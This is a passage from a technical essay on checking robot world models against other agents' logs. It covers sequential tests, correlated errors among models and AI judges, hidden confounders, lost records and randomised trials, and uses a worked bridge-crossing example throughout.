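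The earlier likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem if the tester updates it crossing by crossing. The score starts at 1. Before each crossing, a competing model gives its own failure probability, say 0.05. After the crossing, the tester multiplies the score by the competitor's probability for what happened and divides it by the tested model's probability. Against p = 0.3, each success multiplies the score by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, and each failure divides it by 6. If p really is 0.3, the average multiplier is

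0.7 × (0.95/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.05/0.3) = 1,

so the score is a martingale. A day without a crossing leaves the score unchanged, so it doesn't matter how a version decides when to cross or when to stop.

The tester rejects the model if the score ever reaches 20. If the model is right, the average score is still at most 1 whenever the tester stops, so by the earlier argument the tester wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. This result, Ville's inequality, also underlies the sequential test of Wasserman and colleagues. When p is above 0.3, successes are rarer and the average multiplier is below 1, so the same score tests the robot's whole uncertainty set. The competitor may also learn as the log goes on, as long as it predicts each crossing from earlier ones only.

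Suppose three versions made 6, 31 and 14 crossings, and each failed only on its last. Their failure shares average 9.0%, while the pooled share is 3/51, or 5.9%. The score is 0.77 after the first version's record and passes the rejection threshold of 20 on the second version's eleventh crossing, the seventeenth overall. A test with the number of crossings fixed in advance would have needed 14 to reject with one failure, so being able to stop at any time requires three more crossings.

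As before, the log must record anything that affects both the decision to cross and the outcome, such as the wind. It must also include every crossing, even any that the robot never returned from.

### Earlier checkpoints as a source of variety

Longer training alone can also narrow a policy's behaviour. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, studied this in robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. They ran saved checkpoints repeatedly from the same starting positions and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If a single run from a given start succeeds with probability q, pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − q)^k over all starts.

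If a policy succeeds 50% of the time from one start and 10% from another, its average success rate (pass@1) is 30%, and its average chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs (pass@10) is 83%. If further training changes the two rates to 62% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 31% but pass@10 falls to 50%. Sun and colleagues found this pattern in simulated tasks. Late in training on one task, there was an increase in both the share of starts from which all 32 runs failed and the share from which most runs succeeded.

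They then tested whether the more varied checkpoint also produces a better log for learning dynamics. For each of two simulated tasks, threading an object and tidying away a mug, they built two training sets that shared the same 200 demonstrations. They added 1,000 runs from an earlier checkpoint to one set and 1,000 from the final checkpoint to the other, including failed runs in both. The two checkpoints had similar success rates. They trained the same kind of world model on each set, then tested its predictions on new runs from the whole family of checkpoints. The model predicted three steps ahead in a compressed representation of the images.

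The model trained on the earlier checkpoint's runs had lower error than the one trained on the final checkpoint's runs at every step on both tasks. At the second step, its mean squared error was 0.1033 on threading, compared with 0.1059 for the other model, and 0.1275 on the mug task, compared with 0.1291. These differences of 2.5% and 1.2% are small, and the researchers give no error bars. For comparison, the other model's error on the mug task grew from 0.1003 at the first step to 0.1484 at the third.

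The difference was larger on a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block. The researchers added 200 runs from either epoch 46 of training or the final checkpoint, epoch 200, and tested the models on 100 runs from five checkpoints in between. Over the first four predicted frames, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, was 27.9 for the model given epoch-46 runs and 26.8 for the model given epoch-200 runs. Over the next four frames, it was 25.2 and 24.1. Both gaps are 1.1, which means the epoch-46 model had about 22% less squared pixel error. But the epoch-46 checkpoint was also better at the task, by 10% on pass@1, so its runs may have been more useful because of its skill as well as their variety.

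Another of their experiments tested predictions of what would happen if the robot acted differently, which is closer to the question a cautious robot faces. They trained a value function on the demonstrations and one checkpoint's runs, then used it to compare eight possible actions in the same unfamiliar state. They estimated the true value of each action with 16 simulated runs. In the threading task, the value function ranked pairs of actions correctly 53.4% of the time with the earlier checkpoint's data and 52.1% with the final checkpoint's. In the mug task, the figures were 58.9% and 54.7%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the more varied log was little help in choosing between actions.

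A very early version of a policy mostly acts erratically, so Sun and colleagues chose which early version to use with a rule that balances the policy's best attempts at imitating held-out demonstrations against its typical ones. Logs from earlier versions also cover only the conditions those versions ran in. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) compares its method with a model trained on demonstrations and on runs from intermediate checkpoints, but none of those runs began from the unusual robot positions used in the final test. Its method collects no extra runs and corrects the world model's state using what the robot observes as it acts.

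### Comparing how several policies fail

Records from several agents also let a tester check whether a model reproduces the differences between those agents. *WorldFailBench* did this with 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, which stood in for the real world. Five policies made 50 runs of each task. Three of them were versions of a single policy, fine-tuned on all, half or a fifth of the data. The researchers then ran the same policies from the same starting scenes inside seven world models, where each policy chose its actions based on the generated images. They also repeated the RoboTwin runs to measure how much the results differ by chance.

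In one test, annotators labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. The models' frequencies for these two types were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average, while repeated reference runs differed by 6.1 points.

The failure-stage test measured where in the task each policy failed. The model DW05 best matched the policies' success rates, with an average correlation of 0.597 between predicted and real rates, but its correlation for how often policies failed at particular stages was only 0.052. Repeated reference runs reached correlations of 0.942 for success rates and 0.903 for failure stages.

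In a task of sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the reference runs and while placing it in 16%. The model DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. Runs that fail at the grasp never reach the placing stage, so predicting too few grasp failures also raises the predicted share of placing failures. If the stages occur in the order the researchers list them, 32% of the reference runs reached placing, and half of those failed there. In DreamDojo, 82% reached it, and 56% of those failed. The model's prediction for placing was therefore fairly good, and most of its error was in the grasp. Dividing the failures at each stage by the number of runs that reached it shows where P is wrong.

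The understated changes mentioned earlier come from the boundary test. It used 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's real success rate had differed by at least 30 percentage points, and the researchers remeasured those rates with new runs. Of the 420 changes that the seven models predicted, 400, or 95.2%, were too small. The selection of pairs with large changes partly explains this, because no model can overstate a fall from 100% to 0%. But the models often got the direction wrong as well. The best model for each kind of change predicted the direction correctly for 68.5% of moved objects, 59.0% of turned ones and 75.8% of resized ones, with ties counted as wrong. When one bottle was turned a further 20 degrees, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one no change and two a fall of 20 points.

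Success rates can hide such errors because they combine all types of failure. Suppose a robot skids on 25% of its trips and takes a wrong turn on 5%, while the model predicts 5% skids and 25% wrong turns. The success rate is 70% in both cases, but the model's prediction for each failure is off by 20 percentage points, and an engineer who relied on it would improve the map instead of the tyres. A correlation between success rates is an even weaker check, since it only requires predicted and real rates to rise and fall together across policies. Even on that check, six of the seven models in *WorldFailBench* scored below 0.3.

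This kind of test requires a working copy of each policy as well as a log, because the policy has to react to the images that the model generates. An archive of old logs is more useful if it also contains the policy versions that produced them.

### Replay and closed-loop agreement

Replaying a log in the model keeps the recorded actions fixed. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses new actions in response to the model's predictions, so an early error can change every later action and prediction. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well measures of video quality predict closed-loop results. It used robot runs from human operators and policy checkpoints, and world models that more than 100 teams had submitted to a competition. Annotators graded complete closed-loop runs, assembled from 324,000 generated segments, on a scale of 0 to 3.

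Measures of visual fidelity correlated with these grades at 0.78 on average. Part of that correlation comes from the grading scale, which gives two points for the right outcome and one more for good visual quality. Two measures of stable appearance correlated negatively with the grades, at −0.45 for the background and −0.42 for pixel-level texture. A model that outputs a still picture scores well on both, even though it ignores the robot's actions.

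The researchers conclude that accurate replay doesn't show that a model can evaluate policies. In their closed-loop comparison on four tasks, the competition models often overestimated the policy's success rate, while the researchers' own model stayed closer to the real rates. Short tests can also mislead. By a standard measure of image quality, a model called SVD produced the most realistic images of five general-purpose models over the first 8 seconds of generated video, but the least realistic by the end of 40 seconds.

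*Predicting Closed-Loop Performance of Latent World Models* (Smolyanskiy, 2026) reports a related problem in choosing among checkpoints of the world model itself, in a simulated moon-landing task. The model's validation loss and multi-step prediction error kept improving long after closed-loop performance had collapsed. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, because a planner can choose a policy that visits states the log doesn't cover. Replaying the log still helps to find the cause after a closed-loop test has failed, since it shows which recorded transitions the model gets wrong.

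### Adding failed and noisy runs

Several groups have added failed runs to the training data so that their models would predict failure better. *ProWorld* used 71 hours of simulated data containing varied failures, out of about 6,500 hours in all. The researchers then compared predicted and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. Straight lines fitted to the twelve results were

without failures: predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4
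with failures: predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.5,

with all rates in percent. For a policy that always fails, the fitted prediction drops from 18% to 11%. For one that succeeds 90% of the time, it drops from 87% to 84%, slightly further from the truth. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, because a correlation ignores a constant overestimate. A tester who looked only at the correlation would have seen little wrong with the original model and little benefit from the failures.

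*Physical Canvas* trained its world model to reproduce the outcome of a task as well as the image. A separate classifier, trained on real trajectories, labelled the task as complete or incomplete in both the real frame and the generated one, and training penalised the world model whenever the two labels differed. Over four tasks, the average correlation between predicted and real success rates rose from 0.602 to 0.885, but some measures of image accuracy on the log got slightly worse, and the average error in the gripper's position grew from 0.72 to 0.78 pixels. Smolyanskiy's model, by contrast, became better at predicting the log but less useful for control.

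Adding random noise to a policy's actions also makes the data more varied, as the random steering on the bridge did. *FF-JEPA* (2026) trained a world model on 18,000 of 20,000 runs of a robot policy and held out the rest. Most of the 20,000 runs had noise of varying strength added to the actions, and about 63% succeeded. The world model used no success labels because it only had to predict what happened next. For another task, *FF-JEPA* reserved the best tenth of the demonstrations for a different component and drew the world model's training data only from the rest. *Token-World* (2026) balanced its simulated data by outcome, with 50 successful and 50 failed runs for each of 50 tasks.

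### Whether another agent's log describes the same dynamics

A tester can use another agent's log to check the robot's model only if the same action in the same state would have the same effect for both agents. Otherwise, the tester may reject a correct model or accept a wrong one.

A tester who can put a limit on how much differences in weight, reach and grip between two bodies affect the failure rate can build that limit into the test. Suppose an engineer is confident that the robot's failure probability on the bridge is at most 0.05 above the driver's. To reject a rate of 0.3 or more for the robot, the tester must then reject a rate of 0.25 or more for the driver. With one failure allowed, this takes 18 of the driver's crossings instead of 14. For the break-even rate of 0.2, the number rises from 22 to 30. The 0.05 limit has to come from outside the log, for instance from the two vehicles'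 braking distances.

Data from other robot bodies can also make a learned model worse. Ma and colleagues started with a world model trained on their own robots' data and added demonstrations from other robots. Its score for following the arm's real path fell from 0.257 to 0.148. The average of seven quality scores rose, but only because of the texture stability measure, which the researchers had found to be misleading. Without it, the average fell from 0.62 to 0.59. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) lists its dependence on one robot body and one collection setup as a limitation, and suggests that more varied sources, including other robots and human videos, may help. Whether they help probably depends on how well the model can tell the bodies apart.

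The same numbers can also stand for different actions. One robot's command may be a target position and another's a displacement, so a logged value of 0.3 metres could mean "go to 0.3" or "move by 0.3". *ProWorld* converts commands for the robot's hand into velocities and scales them separately for each type of robot. It also predicts the robot's measured joint positions instead of assuming that the robot carried out each command. That matters for failures, because a blocked arm doesn't reach the commanded position.

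The tester also needs to check each log's time step. In the steering example, the vehicle's expected next position is 0.9·y + 0.5·u, where y is its distance from the centre line and u is the steering. If another vehicle records only every second step and holds its steering in between, its log shows 0.81·y + 0.95·u. A tester who mistook this for a one-step log would conclude that the steering is almost twice as strong as it is, and would reject the correct model. Running the model for two steps before comparing avoids this mistake. However, the two-step log can't determine what happens in a single step, because a vehicle with one-step coefficients of −0.9 and 9.5 gives the same two-step predictions, although it swings from side to side at every step.

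Clocks and cameras can also fall out of sync within a single log. Before releasing their benchmark, Ma and colleagues removed runs with unsynchronised cameras, missing robot states or commands that they couldn't match to the images. For their training data, they also drew the recorded commands onto the video and had a vision-language model check whether the robot followed them. A strict check might also discard real collisions, in which the robot doesn't move as commanded.

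If the two agents have different sensors, the tester can compare only what both recorded. In *Physical Canvas*, fingertip touch sensors provide information about contact and slipping that camera images can leave ambiguous. A log from a robot without such sensors might show that an object fell but not when it began to slip, so the tester could use it to check a prediction of the fall but not of the slip.

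The world may have changed since the log was made. This is a particular problem for avoided places, because the crossings in an archive tend to be among its oldest records. Comparing old and new road trips can reveal a replaced sensor or worn tyres, but it can't show whether the bridge deck has deteriorated. Nine recent crossings without a failure would be enough to reject a failure rate of 0.3 or more, even without the old log. The old log reduces the number of new crossings needed only if the tester has other evidence, such as inspection reports, that the bridge is still in the same condition.

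## When the log shares the agent's blind spots

A log can cause a test to reject a correct model (a false alarm) or fail to reject a wrong one (a false pass). After a false pass, the cautious robot keeps avoiding a good bridge. A false alarm can be more dangerous because it can lead the robot to cross a bridge it was right to avoid.

### Loggers that stay off the same bridge

If the drivers avoid the bridge, as the robot does, their log contains no crossings, so any model of the bridge passes the test. The tester can easily notice this false pass by counting the crossings in the log.

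More drivers help only if they have different reasons for their choices. Suppose each of ten drivers has a 50% chance of avoiding the bridge. If they decide independently, all ten avoid it about one time in a thousand. If they all follow one map, which has a 50% chance of marking the bridge as unsafe, all ten avoid it half the time.

A tester can reasonably treat the drivers' avoidance of the bridge as evidence that it is dangerous if they learned about it from their own crossings. The avoidance is much weaker evidence if they use the same map as the robot, or if each gave up after one unlucky trip, as in the hot stove effect. The log records the drivers' routes but not their reasons for choosing them.

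### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

An engineer might look for logs from another company, on the theory that a different team will have different blind spots. Software engineers once relied on a similar theory in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

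Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

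Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once in two cases. Every shared fault found in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. One explanation the researchers suggest is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

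They warn against generalising from a single program and don't conclude that N-version programming never works. They also mention that all 28 programs, including the trusted one, could in principle share a fault, which their comparison would have missed.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined five systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the screening. In a million cases, these programs had 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, which appeared across systems and languages, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle containing them. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program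 to 131 for a group of three. On 224 other programming problems, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 language models' answers to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

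The overlap depends on error rates as well as correlation. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁·p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. With one way of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, r also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

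Suppose the robot and the logger each wrongly avoid 10% of the safe routes in a region. If their errors are independent, the logger also avoids 10% of the routes that the robot wrongly avoids, so the log can test the other 90%. That 10% rises to 42% if r = 0.36 and to 33% if r = 0.26. Robots may well have different correlations from language models, so an engineer would have to measure r for the actual loggers.

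Adding more loggers has diminishing returns. By a standard formula, n sources with an average correlation of r are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among the errors of ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Under this formula, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1/r, or about 4.8 in the first panel and 2.6 in the second.

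### When the model and the log have the same source

A log can share all of the agent's blind spots. Suppose a simulator makes the bridge fail 40% of the time, and the robot learns p = 0.4 from it. A log of 1,000 crossings from the same simulator will contain about 400 failures and agree with the robot's model, although the real bridge fails 5% of the time. The recorded transitions don't reveal this false pass, so the tester has to find out where the log came from.

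Weather forecasting has a milder version of this problem. Many AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines historical measurements with a physics-based forecasting model. All ten AI models in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) were trained mainly on ERA5. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, also uses ERA5 to judge the results, though it notes that measurements poorly constrain some ERA5 variables, such as surface rainfall. Its test covers years that the models didn't train on, which guards against memorisation but not against errors that recur in ERA5 every year.

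*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) therefore repeated some of its comparisons with a second reference, taken from the operational forecasting system of the European weather centre ECMWF. This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because ERA5 uses an earlier version of the same system. According to the paper, both references contain errors, partly because weather measurements don't cover the whole atmosphere.

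A log's labels can also share the tested model's mistakes if an AI model decided which recorded trips succeeded. Kim's team measured this effect by having one language model grade the answers of others. The grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The overstatement was often larger for models from the same company as the grader.

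Checking one robot world model against another has the same weakness if both learned mainly from successful demonstrations. The overoptimistic released models in *World Models Dream of Success* came from two architecture families. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the model's video showed a successful lift with no visible flaw. Comparing predictions with actual outcomes can reveal such errors. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success rates with those in a reference simulator. A straight line fitted to the baseline predictions put the predicted success rate at 8.7% for a policy that always fails. Additional training on alternative actions removed nearly all of this offset and cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

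### Trips that leave no record

Suppose 40% of crossings of the bridge fail because the robot falls off, and the records of nine in ten failed crossings are lost with the robot. Out of 100 crossings, the log then contains 60 successes and 4 failures, so the logged failure rate is 4/64 = 6.25%.

The cautious robot's set, from 0.3 to 0.5, contains the true rate of 0.4. But even at 0.3, the lowest rate in the set, the chance of four or fewer failures in 64 crossings would be about 3 in a million, so the test rejects the whole set. It also rejects the break-even rate of 0.2. The robot then crosses, expecting to earn about 0.94 a trip, and earns 0.6 when it would have earned 0.8 on the road. A longer log makes the test more certain to reject the set wrongly.

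Missing records can also cause a false pass. Suppose the bridge fails only 5% of the time, every failure leads to an incident report, and only one success in ten leaves a record. The recorded failure rate is then

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095) = 34.5%,

which lies inside the robot's set and appears to confirm its error.

The completed trips in such a log look normal. To correct the failure rate, the tester needs an outside estimate of how many trips are missing. If every success leaves a record but only a share k of the failures do, a recorded rate q corresponds to a true rate of

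q / (q + k·(1 − q)).

With q = 6.25%, the true rate is above 20% if k is below about 27%. The tester can therefore judge whether more than a quarter of failed trips are likely to have left a record, which is easier than estimating exactly how many trips were lost.

### Conditions that only the driver saw

Wind can mislead a tester even if the log includes every trip. Suppose the bridge fails 5% of the time on calm days and 60% on windy ones, and half of all days are windy. The driver looks at the treetops and crosses only when it is calm, but the log has no data on wind.

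In the log, 5% of crossings fail. A robot that can't sense the wind would cross on all days and fail 32.5% of the time, so its set of failure rates, from 0.3 to 0.5, contains the correct rate for its own crossings. The earlier test, which rejects the set if at most one of 14 logged crossings failed, rejects it 85% of the time, and each rejection is a false alarm. After enough such logged crossings, the robot switches from the road, where it averages 0.8 a trip, to the bridge, where it averages 0.675.

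Statisticians call the wind a hidden confounder because it affects both the choice and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road or weather conditions that affect both a driver's braking and the probability of an accident. If drivers brake more on icy roads, braking may appear to cause accidents. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in treating sepsis. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, and also make the patient more likely to die. A model trained without data on the heart condition will overestimate how many deaths the delay causes.

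Hidden variables also complicate the earlier advice to look for steering that the recorded position doesn't explain. In the steering example, the vehicle's next position is 0.9·y + 0.5·u + w, where y is its position, u is the steering and w is a gust. Suppose the driver feels each gust as it arrives and steers u = −y − w. Then w = −y − u, and substituting this into the formula gives

next position = −0.1·y − 0.5·u.

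This is exactly the earlier model with the steering reversed. It fits this driver's log perfectly, and the same log is evidence against the true model. The steering varies a great deal at any given position, so the log would pass a check for leftover variation. That variation helps test a model only if its cause doesn't also affect the outcome.

A single log doesn't show whether this has happened. In the bridge log, the driver crosses on some days and not on others, although the recorded conditions are the same. The driver might be tossing a coin or watching the wind, which the log doesn't record. *Detecting Hidden Confounding In Observational Data Using Multiple Environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) states more generally that nobody can check for such confounders from one dataset without further assumptions.

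### Features that neither the logger nor the robot can see

Suppose the driver can't sense the wind either and crosses whatever the wind. The log shows 32.5%, which is right for a robot that would cross in the same weather, so the shared blind spot doesn't harm this prediction. But the log can't show that a wind gauge would help the robot. With one, the robot could cross on calm days and take the road on windy ones, averaging 0.875 instead of 0.8. A logger with better sensors, such as the expert with full information in the 2018 study of blind spots, could reveal this.

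The prediction goes wrong if the robot's policy leads to different hidden conditions from the logger's. Suppose the bridge is icy at dawn, when 60% of crossings fail, and dry at noon, when 5% fail. Neither vehicle records the ice, and the model's only input there is "at the bridge". If the driver leaves at noon on nine trips in ten and at dawn on the other, the failure rate in the log is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%, but a robot that always leaves at dawn fails 60% of the time.

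Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva (2023), in *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability*, explain why more data from the driver doesn't help. A model fitted to incomplete observations learns an average over the hidden states behind each observation:

sum over hidden states of (share of that state, given the observation and action) × (probability of the next observation from that state).

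The physical world determines the second factor, but the first depends on the policy that produced the log. In one of their examples, two states look identical to the agent, but the same action earns 10 in one and loses 10 in the other. One logging policy always reaches the good state and another always reaches the bad one, so a model fitted to the first policy's log predicts +10 and a model fitted to the second's predicts −10. With enough data, each model correctly predicts the value of the policy that produced its log, but neither can evaluate the other policy.

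The result can be a false pass or a false alarm, depending on which hidden states the logger reached more often. However, the log may show that the recorded state is incomplete. If it were complete, earlier events would not improve the prediction of the next state. Here the departure time does improve the prediction, so a tester who includes it will find that something is missing. This check works only if something in the log is related to the ice.

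Chaudhari and colleagues correct the model by giving each logged transition the trajectory weight for the actions up to that point. For the robot that always leaves at dawn, each dawn trip gets a weight of 10 and each noon trip a weight of 0, and the weighted failure rate is 60%. In most of the environments they tested, ordinary fitting left an error that more data did not remove. The weighted estimates became more accurate as the log grew. The method has the usual loss of precision. It also assumes that the logger chose its actions using only what the log records, so it doesn't help with the driver who watched the treetops.

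### Comparing one logger with another

If the recorded state and action contain everything relevant, the next state shouldn't depend on who acted. A tester with logs from several policies can check this by comparing what happened after the same state and action in each log. Suppose that, for the same recorded state and action, one driver has 2 failures in 40 crossings and another has 13 in 40. If the crossings were equally risky, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time.

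The table shows the failure rates that two long logs would contain in several situations. The wind rows use the 5% and 60% rates, and the rows with lost records use a true failure rate of 40%.

| Situation | First driver's log | Second driver's log | Does the comparison find a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first driver crosses only on calm days, the second on all days | 5% | 32.5% | Yes |
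| Both cross only on calm days | 5% | 5% | No |
| Only the first driver loses nine in ten failure records | 6.25% | 40% | Yes |
| Both lose nine in ten failure records | 6.25% | 6.25% | No |
| Neither driver crosses | No data | No data | No |

The comparison can detect differences between loggers but not what they all share, however long their logs are. The tester still has to explain any difference it finds, since one driver may have watched the wind, lost records, or had worse brakes. Logs from drivers who steer differently can identify the steering model, as in the experiments that switch between controllers, but only if nothing hidden affects both their steering and the vehicle.

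Comparing failure rates directly also gives false alarms when the loggers face different dynamics, such as different bridges. The test by Karlsson and Krijthe allows for this. Suppose the logs come from many towns, each with its own bridge, weather and driver. The tester looks at the drivers who crossed on Monday and checks whether Tuesday's decision helps to predict the outcome of Monday's crossing. If the drivers base their decisions on unlogged wind, Tuesday's decision may well help, because frequent crossings suggest a calm town or a bold driver, and each changes the probability that Monday was windy. Without a hidden confounder, Tuesday's decision should not improve the prediction.

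This conclusion assumes that the towns' characteristics vary independently. If towns with weak bridges tend to hire cautious drivers, the test can falsely indicate a hidden variable. If the drivers' rules and the distribution of the hidden variable are both the same in every town, the test fails to detect the variable, as does the simpler comparison.

In simulations, the test found hidden variables more often when their influence was stronger and when there were more datasets. It became less sensitive when it adjusted for more recorded variables, because this required a difficult statistical test. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, avoid that difficult test by fitting a model of the decisions and a model of the outcomes in each dataset, then checking whether the two sets of fitted parameters are related. A positive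 result still doesn't show which assumption failed.

Checks within a single system have similar limits. Gorbett's team looked for pairs of models that both accepted a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Each such case proves that the models share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as those of two correct models, so this check misses the error.

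### How strong a hidden variable would have to be

If a tester can't tell whether a hidden variable exists, sensitivity analysis shows how much influence it would need to change the decision. Namkoong and colleagues limit that influence with a number Γ. For any two hidden conditions, the odds that the logger takes a given action instead of another may differ by at most a factor of Γ. If a driver crosses on three calm days in four but only one windy day in four, the odds are 3 and 1/3, so Γ is 9. If Γ is 1, the hidden condition has no effect on the choice.

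Suppose the driver crossed on half of all days and failed 5% of the time, or with odds of 1 to 19. On the days without a crossing, the odds of failure could have been up to Γ times as high, or Γ to 19. The highest possible failure rate over all days is therefore

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × Γ/(Γ + 19).

| Γ | Highest failure rate | Lowest value of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.950 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.927 |
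| 5 | 12.9% | 0.871 |
| 10 | 19.7% | 0.803 |
| 28.5 | 32.5% | 0.675 |
| No limit | 52.5% | 0.475 |

The bridge stays better than the road until Γ reaches about 10.2. Namkoong's team calls such a threshold the design sensitivity. These figures assume a very long log. With a short one, the tester must also allow for random error in the 5% figure.

The right value of Γ can't be read from the log. Namkoong and colleagues recommend choosing it with expert knowledge, such as by asking the people who made the decisions. In the wind example, the driver never crosses the bridge in high wind, so no finite Γ is large enough. A tester could learn this by asking the driver. If the tester instead guessed that Γ was at most 5, they would send the robot onto the bridge.

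The method works much better when a hidden variable affects only one decision. In a simulated sepsis ward, a hidden illness affected only the first decision, whether to give antibiotics. The researchers' bounds still showed that giving antibiotics was better up to a Γ of 5.6, while a cruder method stopped working at 1.75. When a hidden variable affects every decision, the bias can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that bounds for this case stop being informative at a Γ of about 1.5.

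In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, a hidden coin toss determines whether a task succeeds, and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 2, the logger picks the first of two actions 59% of the time when the toss will bring success and 41% of the time otherwise. Among runs in which the logger picked the first action ten times in a row, successes outnumber failures by 2⁵ to 1, a success rate of 97%. A policy that always takes the first action would succeed half the time.

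If the range of possible values is too wide to support a decision, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation without more data that resolve the confounding. Liao's team combine several kinds of additional data, including instruments and proxies, and then plan for the worst case that remains plausible. An instrument affects the logger's choice and influences the outcome only through that choice. Roadworks that force the driver onto the bridge would qualify if they were scheduled without regard to the wind. A proxy is a recorded trace of the hidden variable, such as ferry cancellations on windy days. The method depends on assumptions about what causes what, and the log may not contain enough information to check them.

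### Audits and randomised crossings

An audit can reveal missing trips if it uses records that a failure can't destroy. In the example of lost records, a toll gate at the start of the bridge would have counted 100 departures, while the log contains 64 completed crossings. The true failure rate is therefore between 4%, if all 36 missing trips succeeded, and 40%, if they all failed. The upper limit is high enough that a cautious robot would stay on the road. Future logs will be easier to audit if each record starts at departure, so that a lost trip appears as an unfinished entry. An auditor can also learn the driver's habits, for example by interviewing the driver or matching the crossings to weather records.

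None of this helps if nobody has crossed the bridge, and an audit may miss a hidden variable that nobody suspects. In either case, the tester needs new crossings on randomly chosen days. If a coin toss decides when to cross, the choice doesn't depend on the wind, so the crossings have the true average failure rate of 32.5%. The test that rejects the robot's set when at most one of 14 crossings fails would then do so wrongly about 3% of the time, compared with 85% for the driver's calm-day crossings.

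The 14 crossings produce about 4.6 failures on average, which may be too many if each one destroys a robot. They also earn 1.75 fewer units of reward in total than taking the road would. The tester can reduce the risk by using a cheap vehicle or a safety line, as long as these don't change the outcome being measured.

The driver also has to follow the random assignments. If the driver refuses to cross on the windy days that the coin selects, the remaining crossings are calm ones again and the failure rate falls back to 5%. The tester therefore has to record every assigned crossing, including the refused ones. Fourteen crossings in one calm month would underestimate the risk for the year. If the ice depends on when the vehicle left home, the tester has to start the trips at the times when the robot would start, as well as randomising the choice at the bridge.
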